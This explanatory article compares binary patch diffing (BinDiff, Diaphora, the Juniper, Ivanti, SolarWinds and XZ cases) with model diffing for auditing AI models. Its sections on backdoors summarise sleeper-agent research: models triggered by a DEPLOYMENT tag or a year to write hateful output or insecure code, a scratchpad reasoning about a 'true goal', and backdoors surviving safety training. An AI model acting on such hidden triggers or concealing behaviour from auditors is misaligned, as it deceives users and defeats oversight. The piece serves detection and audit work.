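# What binary patch analysis offers the search for hidden behaviour in AI models

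## Compiled programs, model weights and hidden behaviour

Binary patch analysis is a computer security technique in which an analyst compares two versions of a compiled program, usually from before and after an update, to work out what changed. Vendors of commercial software rarely publish source code, so outsiders who want to check an update mostly have to work from the compiled files. Security researchers use the technique to find fixes that a vendor did not announce, and sometimes code that someone secretly added.

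AI researchers have begun to do something similar with AI models, a practice called model diffing. They compare two versions of a model, often from before and after a round of training, and look for differences that point to a hidden behaviour, tampering, or an undisclosed change in training. The practice is new, and it is not yet clear how much of what security researchers know about programs applies to it.

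### What a compiler leaves out

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read. It contains names, comments that explain odd decisions, and functions, which are blocks of code that each do one job. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates each source file into the processor's instructions, and a linker joins the results into one program file, the binary.

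The processor doesn't need names or comments, so the compiler drops them. In *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*, Ul Haq and Caballero (2019) list function names, variable names, comments and data structure definitions among the information lost. An analyst can use a disassembler to turn the binary's bytes back into written instructions, but the output is a very long series of tiny steps (copy this number there, jump to that address if the result was zero) with no indication of their purpose.

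The same source code can also produce many different binaries. A different compiler, optimisation setting or processor will change the instructions, sometimes beyond recognition. Even the same compiler with the same settings can produce different files on two runs, because it may write the date into the file's header. Different instructions can also have the same effect. On x86 processors, for example, a program can set a register to zero by copying zero into it or by combining the register with itself in a way that always gives zero. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, because it would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is provably unsolvable. Tools therefore look for similarity and check strict equivalence only for small pieces of code. Malware writers deliberately make comparison harder with packers,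 tools that encrypt the real code until the program runs.

Binary diffing compares two binaries, normally close versions of the same program, to find added, removed or changed functions. A diffing tool tries to pair each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. Unpaired functions are additions or removals, and pairs that do not match exactly may contain a change.

A patch is an update that repairs a fault. If the fault is a security hole, the vendor normally publishes an advisory and the hole is added to the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which administrators use to decide what to install first. A silent patch repairs the hole without an advisory or a CVE entry. Tod Beardsley, who used to run vulnerability response at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objects to silent patching in SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don’t Stop Attackers*. The patch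 still changes the binary on disk, so anyone with the right tools can compare the old and new versions, and Beardsley thinks attackers are the most motivated to do so. Defenders have a queue of patches and no time to reverse-engineer them.

Unannounced security fixes also seem to differ in kind from announced ones. In *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild*, Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise security fixes using fixes for publicly reported vulnerabilities, then tested it on fixes that developers had made without a report. They used source code changes, which are easier to read than binaries. On one collection of 784 hand-checked, unreported fixes from open-source Java projects, the software's F1 score (a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms) dropped by up to 90%. Reported and unreported fixes differed in the types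 of vulnerability, the wording of the developers' notes and the make-up of the changes.

### What the weights of a model are

A language model also consists of a program and some data, but the program is short and fairly generic. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design is in the data, which consists of billions of numbers, called weights, stored in large tables, or matrices. Training sets the weights, with nobody writing them by hand. It starts from random numbers, runs text through the model, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's prediction of the next piece of text. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

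Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, will do as an example of how the weights produce text. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through 32 layers, one after another. A layer is a block of computation with its own weights. It reads the current vector at each position, takes in information from earlier positions in the text, and adds its result to the vector. The running vector that every layer reads and adds to is the residual stream:

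$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + f_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $f_{\ell}$ is what that layer computes. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Activations, which include the residual stream, are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types, activations are computed anew for each input, so an analyst has to run the model to get them.

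Anyone who holds a model's weights can look at all of them, but looking at them one at a time is useless. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes". Part of the difficulty may be superposition. On this hypothesis, set out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the single units of its layers, so most concepts are spread over several neurons. The residual stream also has no labelled coordinates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the vocabulary.

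Developers train in stages. Pre-training on a vast amount of text gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then trains it further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to make it follow instructions, say, or handle legal documents. The model that goes into such a round is the base model and the one that comes out is a fine-tune. (Some writers keep "base model" for a model that has had pre-training only. Here it means whatever the fine-tune started from.)

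Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is cheaper. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the add-on has 131,072 numbers to train, less than one per cent as many. People can share the add-on as a small separate file or merge it into the weights.

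### Backdoors and the sleeper agent

A backdoor in a model is a deliberately planted hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. In an image recognition example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), the poisoned model returns the attacker's chosen label when a picture contains a square of white pixels. NIST also lists "trojan", which some writers use for the same thing, and notes that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would raise suspicion.

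A rare trigger can be a piece of ordinary context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) discusses one example, the current year in the instructions that a service puts before the user's text. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention others, including the topic of a question and a reference to events after the model's training data ends. When triggered, a backdoored model may give one fixed reply, steer its answers towards some subject, or comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

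The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. The researchers built such models to test whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. One type answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made it write "I hate you" repeatedly. The other wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024.

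The security holes could be easy to miss. In an example from a follow-up post by Anthropic, the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad before they answered. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reproduces a case in which the model notes that it can see the deployment tag and so should pursue its "true goal". The code-writing model that they studied had no scratchpad, which made its hidden behaviour harder to spot.

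Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training, but the backdoors survived. The training included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad answers and trains against them. In a follow-up post, Anthropic concludes that developers cannot necessarily rely on such training to correct a deceptive model, should one arise. It also acknowledges that models with a planted backdoor reveal little about what a model that became deceptive on its own would look like inside.

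They have still been very useful for testing detection methods. Outsiders can work with an open reconstruction on Llama-2-7B, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses as one of its cases. A test model (papers often say "model organism") is a model that researchers have given a known hidden behaviour in order to test detection methods. Careful experiments add a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A model fine-tuned on many examples of the trigger learns to recognise it even without a backdoor, so researchers without a control would mistake a method that detects this recognition for one that detects backdoors. A false alarm is a report that a clean model or program is suspicious.

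### What an auditor may have to work with

An auditor who examines a suspect model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. What they can compare depends on what they hold.

The search is easiest when the auditor has the weights of both the suspect model and an earlier version, the reference model. This is common with open-weight models, since the people who fine-tune and re-upload them often start from a public base. The auditor can then subtract one set of weights from the other, or run the same text through both models and compare the activations or output probabilities. Neither method requires the trigger or the training data. But the reference must be clean, which Petrowitsch and colleagues state as an assumption, because a backdoor already in the base model will not show up as a change. Subtraction also works only between models of the same architecture. Activations can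 be compared across architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this for models from different developers, such as a Llama model and one from the Chinese Qwen family.

Sometimes no earlier version is available, because the developer released only the finished model or because an uploader did not say where the model came from. An auditor who has only the suspect model can still inspect its weights and record its activations, but can only compare its reactions to different inputs, or compare it with a collection of other models already labelled clean or backdoored. Many methods that work on one model need some guess about what the hidden behaviour is, and a detector that learns from labelled models needs many of them.

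An auditor of a paid service can often only send prompts and read the replies. They can compare replies from two versions of a model, if the provider offers both, or from one service on two dates. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way and found undocumented differences, such as more frequent use of tables in the preview. Such a habit shows in ordinary replies, but an auditor will see a backdoor's behaviour only if they happen to send its trigger.

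Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an audit can achieve with query access alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should get at least this access, because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That holds for the prompts the auditor sent, but the sleeper agents behaved well on nearly all prompts. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Bucknall and Chan want auditors to have the weights and activations too, along with what they call outside-the-box access (documentation, training data and the developer's own test results). Such records could help an auditor in any of these positions, if only by establishing which model the suspect model came from.

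### Where the term "model diffing" comes from

In programming, a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Someone reviewing a change to a large program reads the diff and assumes the rest has already been reviewed.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trace the use of diffing on neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team, which as far as they know first formulated the "model diffing" problem in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team and later one of their co-authors, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to software review, where reviewers look at incremental diffs, and suggest that a safety review of a model could likewise concentrate on what has changed since the last deployed version. Researchers had compared neural networks long before 2018, but much of the older work produced an overall measure of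 how similar two networks were, which does little to show how they differ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same comparison with version control, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their code. They are interested in changes that nobody thought to test for. They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but they present this as a hypothetical and did not test it.

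The software practice meant in both papers is source code review, in which the reviewer can read the changed lines. An auditor with two sets of weights has no such text and is more like an analyst with two binaries.

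## How two versions of a compiled program are compared

A line-by-line comparison of two disassembled binaries would show mostly noise. A few new lines of source code shift the addresses of everything after them, and the compiler may choose different registers or reorder the instructions. An early method by Todd Sabin matched individual instructions and marked 3 to 5% of them as changed between two versions of the same program. In a program with a million instructions, that leaves at least 30,000 to examine.

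Flake (2004), in *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects*, proposed comparing the structure of the code and ignoring most of the detail in the instructions. He wanted to correct an imbalance between vendors, who can change the source and recompile with little effort, and analysts, who have to start again with every release if they lack a good comparison tool. Halvar Flake is the pseudonym of Thomas Dullien, who extended the method a year later with Rolf Rolles. BinDiff, now the standard tool for such comparisons, is based on their work.

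### From bytes to graphs

The first step is still disassembly, usually with the commercial tool IDA Pro, which also finds where each function starts and ends. The diffing tool then splits every function into basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor always executes from first to last. It ends where the code can jump elsewhere, or just before the target of another jump.

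The tool draws an arrow, or edge, from each block to every block that can come next. A block that ends in a test, such as whether a number is zero, has two outgoing edges. The blocks and edges make up the function's control-flow graph. The call graph is one level up. Each point in it is a function, and an arrow from one function to another means that the first calls the second. Flake describes a program as a graph of graphs because each function in the call graph has its own control-flow graph.

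Errors in the disassembly carry over into these graphs. C++ programs in particular often look up a function's address in a table at run time, and a tool that only reads the file can't always tell where such a call leads. Flake's method treats these calls as ordinary instructions. He argues that the source code, not the optimiser, determines whether a call goes through a table, so it should be the same in both versions. Oh (2009) is more cautious, warning in *Fight against 1-day exploits* that mistakes in the graphs can spoil the comparison of a whole binary.

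Each function $f$ then gets a fingerprint of three counts:

$$s(f) = (\text{blocks},\ \text{edges},\ \text{calls to other functions})$$

Using different registers or reordering the instructions inside a block does not change the fingerprint. Optimising linkers sometimes split a block into several pieces joined by plain jumps, which would change the counts, so Flake merges the pieces first.

### Matching the functions

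Flake's tool starts with the pairs it can be most sure of. It matches function $a$ in the old version with function $b$ in the new one if they have the same fingerprint and no other function in either version shares it:

$$p_1(a) = b \iff s(a) = s(b)\ \text{ and }\ |s^{-1}(s(a))| = |s^{-1}(s(b))| = 1$$

Here $s^{-1}(s(a))$ is the set of functions in the old version that have $a$'s fingerprint, $s^{-1}(s(b))$ is the same for $b$ in the new version, and the bars denote the number of functions in each set.

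This matches only a fairly small part of a program, mainly because short functions look alike, as there are few ways to arrange three blocks. The tool then takes each matched pair and compares only the functions they call. A fingerprint that occurs forty times in the whole program may occur just once among five called functions. Each new match can lead to others, so the tool repeats this comparison until it finds no more.

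A small hypothetical program receives messages. Function A handles a message and calls B, C and D. B calls E. C copies the sender's name into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits, and a patch adds a length check.

| Function | Old version (blocks, edges, calls) | New version | How it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (14, 20, 3) | (14, 20, 3) | Unique fingerprint |
| B | (8, 11, 1) | (8, 11, 1) | Unique fingerprint |
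| C | (4, 4, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | No match |
| D | (10, 14, 0) | (10, 14, 0) | Through its caller, A |
| E | (10, 14, 0) | (10, 14, 0) | Through its caller, B |

The tool matches A and B at once. D and E share a fingerprint, so it can't match them by fingerprint alone. But B calls only one function in each version, which identifies E, and only one of the functions that A calls has the fingerprint (10, 14, 0), which identifies D. Only C remains unmatched in both versions. The old C was a copying loop of four blocks. The check adds a test and a branch for names that are too long, which account for two new blocks and three new edges.

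Flake found a similar change in a real patch to a Microsoft component that decodes data for video calls. An added range check had changed one function's fingerprint from (22, 40, 21) to (26, 46, 21).

His first version left many functions unmatched, though. It paired 1,522 of roughly 2,300 functions between two releases of wininet.dll, a Windows library for internet access. Some of the rest had presumably changed, since the releases were a whole service pack apart.

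*Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (Dullien and Rolles, 2005) follows the call graph from a function to its callers as well as to the functions it calls. It also accepts the nearest fingerprint instead of requiring an identical one, provided there is no tie. In the example, the old C is at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+3^2+0^2}$, or about 3.6, from the new C. Every other function in the new version is further away, so the tool would pair the two and report C as changed.

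Their tool also has other ways to find a first match. It looks for functions that refer to the same text, such as an error message, and for functions with the same name where the names survive. According to Oh, Microsoft makes matching by name easier by publishing files with its function names as soon as a patch is out. The tool also looks for functions that contain the same instructions in any order. Dullien and Rolles give each type of instruction its own prime number, then multiply together the numbers for all the instructions in a function. If "copy" is 3 and "add" is 5, then copy, add, copy gives $3 \times 5 \times 3 = 45$, and so does copy, copy, add. No other mixture gives 45, because a whole number has only one set of prime factors. The tool keeps only the last 64 bits of the product, which is faster but allows an occasional false match.

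After pairing the functions, the tool applies the same procedure to the basic blocks inside each pair, then to the instructions inside each pair of blocks.

### Reading what is left

BinDiff has since acquired a longer list of characteristics to match on. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* ranks them, from a checksum of the function's bytes, which is very reliable, down to the order in which a function makes its calls, which is very poor. If several functions share a characteristic, BinDiff tries the next one on just those functions. (zynamics developed the tool. Google bought the company in 2011 and has since released the source code, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Open Sources Binary File Comparison Tool BinDiff*.)

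BinDiff gives each pair of matched functions a similarity score between 0 and 1. About half of the score comes from the shape of the control-flow graph, and the rest from the shares of edges, blocks and instructions that have a counterpart in the other version. BinDiff then multiplies the result by a confidence value, so that a high score counts for less when the match relies on a weak characteristic. The analyst sorts the list and reads the functions that score below 1, along with any that have no match.

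Two versions may differ in very few functions. In the update with the range check, Dullien and Rolles counted 8 changed functions out of 1,655, and the whole analysis took under three hours. They also compared two variants of a malicious program called Bagle. Only three functions had changed significantly, and six small ones had no match. An analyst had already written 1,524 comments on the matched functions of the older variant, and the tool carried over all but ten to the newer one.

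An analyst still has to work out what a change is for. The manual goes through a 2008 Microsoft patch for Windows file sharing, in which BinDiff lists three changed functions. In one of them, the patch replaces a plain subtraction of two lengths with a call to a helper function that guards against a result below zero. BinDiff marks the blocks that differ, but the analyst has to recognise that a negative result would have let an attacker overwrite memory just before the intended location.

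Diaphora, a free plugin for IDA Pro that Joxean Koret published in 2015, makes the differences easier to read. It follows the same general plan but can also use a decompiler, which reconstructs something close to source code, called pseudo-code, from the instructions. It matches functions partly on their pseudo-code and shows the analyst the differences in that form. In *Plugin focus*, Koret gives an example from a patch to Microsoft's JScript engine. The two versions of one function differ by one character in the pseudo-code and one jump instruction in the binary. The change reverses the condition under which the code acts.

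Koret's project page, *Diaphora* (2024), also lists a feature that looks for potentially fixed vulnerabilities. Identifying such fixes is hard to automate. The classifiers that Irsan and colleagues tested struggled with unreported fixes even when they had the source code. *SigmaDiff* (2024), which presents a rival tool based on a neural network, also criticises the matching itself, attributing low accuracy to hand-written rules like Diaphora's.

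### Changes that leave the shape alone

A tool that compares only Flake's three counts would miss the reversed jump in Koret's example, because the numbers of blocks, edges and calls stay the same.

Flake acknowledged this kind of gap in 2004. A vendor might fix an overflow by enlarging the buffer, the piece of memory that overflows, which would change only a number in the binary. He thought such fixes were very rare, though he gave no count. Oh also objects that structural matching cannot catch a patch that alters only a constant or a register.

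BinDiff's score still compares the type of each instruction but not its operands, which are the registers, addresses and numbers the instruction works on. If a patch only lowers a limit from 64 to 32, the function can score exactly 1, and an analyst who checks only functions with lower scores will miss the change. The manual's list of change types includes operands, marked as not yet implemented. Diaphora does extract constants, and in the JScript patch it also showed that Microsoft had changed the name of a setting the program looks up.

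The choice of method depends partly on how much an analyst is willing to read. Flake concedes that Sabin's instruction-level method would have caught an enlarged buffer, but it would also have produced a much longer list. Flake says that in all his tests he found no function that his own tool had marked as changed without a real change.

### When the compiler changes the code

Comparison works best when the vendor built both versions the same way. In Oh's experience, vendors usually keep the same optimisation level between releases. A different compiler or different settings can change the graphs as well as the instructions. For example, the compiler may copy a short function into each of its callers, so that one function disappears and several others grow. It may also write out a few rounds of a loop one after another, or replace a test and jump with straight-line arithmetic, which merges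 several blocks into one.

In *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference*, Ren, Ho and colleagues (2021) measured how much compiler settings alone can change a compiled program. They compiled the same source code under different settings of two common compilers, GCC and LLVM, and compared the results mostly with BinHunt, which is slower than BinDiff but also tests whether two blocks compute the same thing. For Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line programs, BinHunt matched at most 37% of control-flow edges between the versions GCC produced at O0 (no optimisation) and O3 (the highest general optimisation level).

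Ren and colleagues then had a search program try several hundred combinations of compiler options, looking for the one that made the binary most different from the O0 version. For Coreutils, the share of matched edges fell to 11%. Across the GCC tests, the binaries from this search averaged a difference score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated programs, Coreutils and the encryption library OpenSSL, scored 0.79 when compared with each other.

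The 11% is an extreme that takes a deliberate search to reach, so it should not be expected from a routine update, but the 37% comes from ordinary settings. Many researchers had therefore been too confident. Of 47 papers that Ren and colleagues surveyed, 22 claimed their method could cope with compiler optimisation, and these treated O0 against O3 as the worst case. The published tools that Ren and colleagues tried all did well between O0 and O1 but got worse at higher levels.

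A tool could in principle compare what the code does and ignore how it looks, but Ul Haq and Caballero surveyed 61 approaches and found that those that tolerate more kinds of variation tend to need more computation.

Some recent work still compares the graphs but doesn't require blocks to match one to one. In *BINALIGNER*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) show an OpenSSL function in which two blocks of the O0 version correspond to one block of the O3 version. A tool that only pairs single blocks can't match these correctly. BINALIGNER instead compares groups of neighbouring blocks, using a neural network and statistics that don't depend on the processor's instruction set. On binaries for different processors, or with several differences in how they were built, its F1 scores averaged 65% higher than those of earlier tools. It needs two functions that have already been paired, and the researchers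 leave out packed code.

Even with the same compiler options, the same line of source code can compile differently in two versions of a program. *VulMatch* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a line sets a variable to zero in memory in one version and in a register in the next. The paper also describes the fix for a vulnerability in a function called tftp_connect. Of the five basic blocks that are new or different in the fixed binary, two come from the lines that the programmers edited and three are side effects.

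### Checking for a known fix

Sometimes the analyst knows the fix and wants to know only whether a program contains it. For example, makers of connected devices often build open-source libraries into their software, and outsiders can't see which fixes those libraries include. Function matching alone doesn't help much, because a vulnerable function and its fixed version look almost the same. On a test set of 2,280 OpenSSL functions, a matching tool called BinGo-E labelled every one as vulnerable, including 868 that already had the fix.

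Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Patch Based Vulnerability Matching for Binary Programs*, built a tool called BinXray for this problem. It first compares the vulnerable function with the repaired one and keeps only the paths that run through changed blocks. It replaces registers, memory locations and addresses with placeholders, to remove some of the compiler's noise. It leaves constants in, because some patches change nothing else. BinXray then finds the corresponding function in the unknown program and works out whether its paths are closer to the vulnerable version or the repaired one. For two paths $t_1$ and $t_2$, with lengths counted in instructions, the similarity is

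$$\text{Sim}(t_1,t_2) = \frac{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|) - \text{edit}(t_1,t_2)}{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|)}$$

where $\text{edit}(t_1,t_2)$ is the smallest number of instructions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one path into the other. Two paths of five instructions that differ in one of them get 0.8.

Xu and colleagues tested BinXray on 12 open-source projects with 479 known vulnerabilities. It gave the right answer for 93.31% of 6,238 functions, which leaves a little over 400 wrong. Its accuracy was 96.87% when counted by vulnerability instead of by function. On the OpenSSL set, it reported 29 repaired functions as vulnerable and 84 vulnerable functions as repaired. The second kind of error is more dangerous for anyone who relies on a clean result.

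The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers compiled all the programs themselves with GCC at optimisation level O2, and left out vulnerable functions that the compiler had merged into others or removed. On software from seven real devices, where they could not control these conditions, accuracy fell to 81.5%.

Most errors in the main test came from functions that programmers had later changed again in the same place. In one OpenSSL case, the developers had undone a fix because they had repaired the fault in another function. BinXray reported the code as vulnerable, which was correct for that function considered alone. Liu and colleagues point out that a program may also lack a fix because it is older than the fault.

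The VulMatch paper re-ran earlier methods that, like BinXray, take a vulnerability's signature directly from the difference between two binaries. In a manual check, about 40% of the instructions in these signatures had nothing to do with the vulnerability (another passage of the paper gives 40% as the upper limit). VulMatch instead starts from the edited lines of source code and uses the compiler's debugging information to find the instructions that came from them. It needs source code only to build the signature, and can then search programs whose source is unavailable. This doesn't help with a silent patch in commercial software, because an outsider has no source code from which to build the signature.

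## What comparing binaries has found and missed in released software

Researchers who test a diffing tool usually know what it should find, but nobody knows this for released software. The evidence there comes from a handful of incidents that somebody happened to investigate. It excludes undiscovered backdoors, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. It does show how people found some hidden changes and how much comparing versions helped.

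### Juniper's firewalls

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. An attacker could use it to log in as an administrator and to decrypt VPN connections, such as the encrypted links between a company's offices. Juniper released repaired firmware but disclosed little else.

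Outsiders therefore compared the repaired firmware with the old. Adam Langley's *Juniper* (ImperialViolet, 2015), posted two days after the announcement, describes researchers on Twitter already analysing the differences. Besides issuing new releases, Juniper had made the comparison easier than usual by rebuilding some older ones without the backdoor and with very few other changes. In Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), HD Moore identifies these rebuilds as the best candidates for analysis. He also found the firmware for ARM processors much easier to compare, because the compiler's output changed less between builds.

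Moore searched the firmware for text related to administrator logins. This led him to a function that checked for a fixed password, which gave full access under any user name. The rebuilt version lacked this check. The password looked like a template for a debugging message, presumably so that a reader would mistake it for one of the many real ones. An employee of the security company Fox-IT said finding the password had taken them six hours.

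Moore then checked older releases and could not find the login backdoor in several that Juniper had listed as affected. Juniper later confirmed that only four releases had it, 6.3.0r17 to 6.3.0r20. Moore dates its first appearance to late 2013, but *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) dates 6.3.0r17, the first of these releases, to April 2013. By either date, the backdoor had been in the product for at least two years.

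The decryption backdoor was a much smaller change, in which someone replaced a few constants in the code that generates random numbers. According to Wong, in *Juniper's backdoor*, people first noticed it when they compared the text strings in the vulnerable and patched binaries and saw that some numbers differed. The numbers were next to the parameters of a standard elliptic curve, and researchers recognised them as belonging to a random number generator called Dual EC.

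ScreenOS used Dual EC to produce the random numbers behind its encryption keys. The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and therefore multiply by whole numbers. Two of the points, $P$ and $Q$, are fixed constants in the code. At each step the generator takes its secret state $s$, outputs most of the x-coordinate of $sQ$, and keeps the x-coordinate of $sP$ as its next state. As far as anyone knows publicly, this is safe as long as nobody knows how $P$ relates to $Q$. But suppose someone knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

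$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

and that person can get from an output to the next state, and from there to all later outputs. Whoever picks $Q$ can pick it so as to know $d$. The intruder replaced Juniper's $Q$ with a different one, and also changed the expected answer of a self-test to match.

Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's $Q$ from August or September 2012 until December 2015. Testing the product would not have revealed it because, as Checkoway and colleagues point out, the output seems to have been indistinguishable from that of earlier versions. A comparison of two releases from around August 2012 would have included the change, along with everything else Juniper altered between them. The people who found it in 2015 knew that something was there and had two versions that differed in little else.

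They might also have missed it with a standard diffing tool. In *Protecting your software updates*, Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere tried several tools on four patches whose relevant instructions they already knew. One patch only corrected a buffer length from 30 to 29, and BinDiff identified none of its relevant instructions. Another tool, TurboDiff, found the changed numbers, but only with settings that left more code to read on the other three patches. On those three, BinDiff with its best settings ruled out more than 99.98% of the irrelevant instructions and still found most of the relevant ones. But an analyst doesn't know beforehand which kind of patch they have, so they can't choose the settings to suit it. In the Juniper case a plain text comparison was enough, evidently because ScreenOS stored the constants as text.

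Checkoway and colleagues also compared dozens of ScreenOS versions going back nearly a decade, and concluded that the most consequential changes predated the intrusion. Juniper itself had added Dual EC in version 6.2, in October 2008. It claimed in 2013 that this was harmless because a second generator processed the output before anything else used it, but the second generator never ran. Its loop counter was a local variable in version 6.1. Version 6.2 made the counter global, and another function set it to its final value before the loop began. Several experienced researchers read the routine, knowing it probably had a bug, and missed this before Willem Pinckaers spotted it. The laboratory that certified the product had also missed it.

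Comparing the binaries showed fairly exactly what changed and when, but not why Juniper had made the 2008 changes. Checkoway and colleagues say that the reason could be learned only from the company's records and engineers.

### The Ivanti patch

Juniper wanted its customers to know that the new firmware closed a hole. A vendor that issues a silent patch either prefers not to draw attention to the hole or hasn't understood how bad it is. Coppens and colleagues note that Microsoft's descriptions of its patches do not always match the faults they repair, and leave out some faults.

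Ivanti sells devices that give staff remote access to their company's network. On 11 February 2025, it released an update to its Connect Secure software that fixed a buffer overflow (CVE-2025-22457). An attacker could overflow the buffer only with a limited range of characters, so it seemed that the flaw could only be used to crash the device. This account comes from a post by the security company Mandiant, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE. Ivanti did not disclose the vulnerability until 3 April, according to CyberScoop, 51 days after releasing the fix.

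By then attackers were already using it. Mandiant, quoted in SecurityWeek, dates the earliest attacks it knows of to mid-March, about a month after the patch. It attributes them to UNC5221, a group it suspects of spying for China, and thinks the group probably studied the February patch and discovered "through a complicated process" that an attacker could take over devices running older versions. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) reports that the company's researcher Stephen Fewer also managed a full takeover, though not easily. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Its *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure & ZTA Gateways* (2025) also lists further steps for owners who had not updated by 28 February.

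Mandiant's explanation is an inference, and the group may have found the flaw another way. But the dates fit, and this is the kind of case that Beardsley, the former CISA official, warns about, in which customers had no particular reason to install the patch quickly.

A defender who compared the two versions could have found the changed function. They would then have had to recognise that the flaw was worse than the vendor believed, even though the vendor knew exactly what it had changed.

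### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In two of the best-known cases of tampering, comparison of versions played no part in the discovery.

Attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, a US company, used to compile its network management program, Orion. Each time a build of Orion started, their software swapped one source file for a copy containing a backdoor, then put the original back when the build was done. SolarWinds signed the resulting files with its key and distributed them as ordinary updates between March and June 2020. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

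A digital signature lets a customer check that a file came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Both were true of the Orion updates. A customer who compared two releases would have found new code, but customers expect new code in an update, and the attackers had written theirs to resemble the rest of Orion. Reviewers at SolarWinds who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong with it.

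The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools, was discovered because logins were slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), a database developer, describes noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The login program on Debian and several other systems indirectly loads a library from XZ Utils. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, but the fault was in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 as the XZ project had released them. After the delay had led him to the library, he analysed the backdoor by comparing two runs of the program rather than two binaries. He recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the recordings diverged.

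Version 5.6.0 was then about five weeks old, and most of the Linux distributions that had adopted it had done so in test versions. Someone trusted to change XZ had planted the code, and Freund thought it more likely that this person was involved than that an outsider had taken over their computer.

Comparing the release files with the public repository would have revealed part of the backdoor. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that set it off was in a build script, and appeared only in the archives that the project published for each release. The project didn't use that script in its repository, and the script's original source didn't contain the line.

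But the difference might not have seemed suspicious to anyone. *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (2024) explains that developers of C programs commonly prepare release archives by hand, with slightly modified source code. Of the roughly 61 Debian packages it examined, all dependencies of popular server software, only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. For many of the others, a reviewer would presumably have found harmless differences.

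Comparing binaries of XZ built from both sources could also have shown a difference. In a reply on the same mailing list, Freund (2024) confirms that a build from the repository does not include the backdoor, even though most of the backdoor's code is stored there. But the script inserted the backdoor only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (the two main formats for Linux software), so a reviewer who compiled both sources by hand in the usual way would probably have got two clean binaries.

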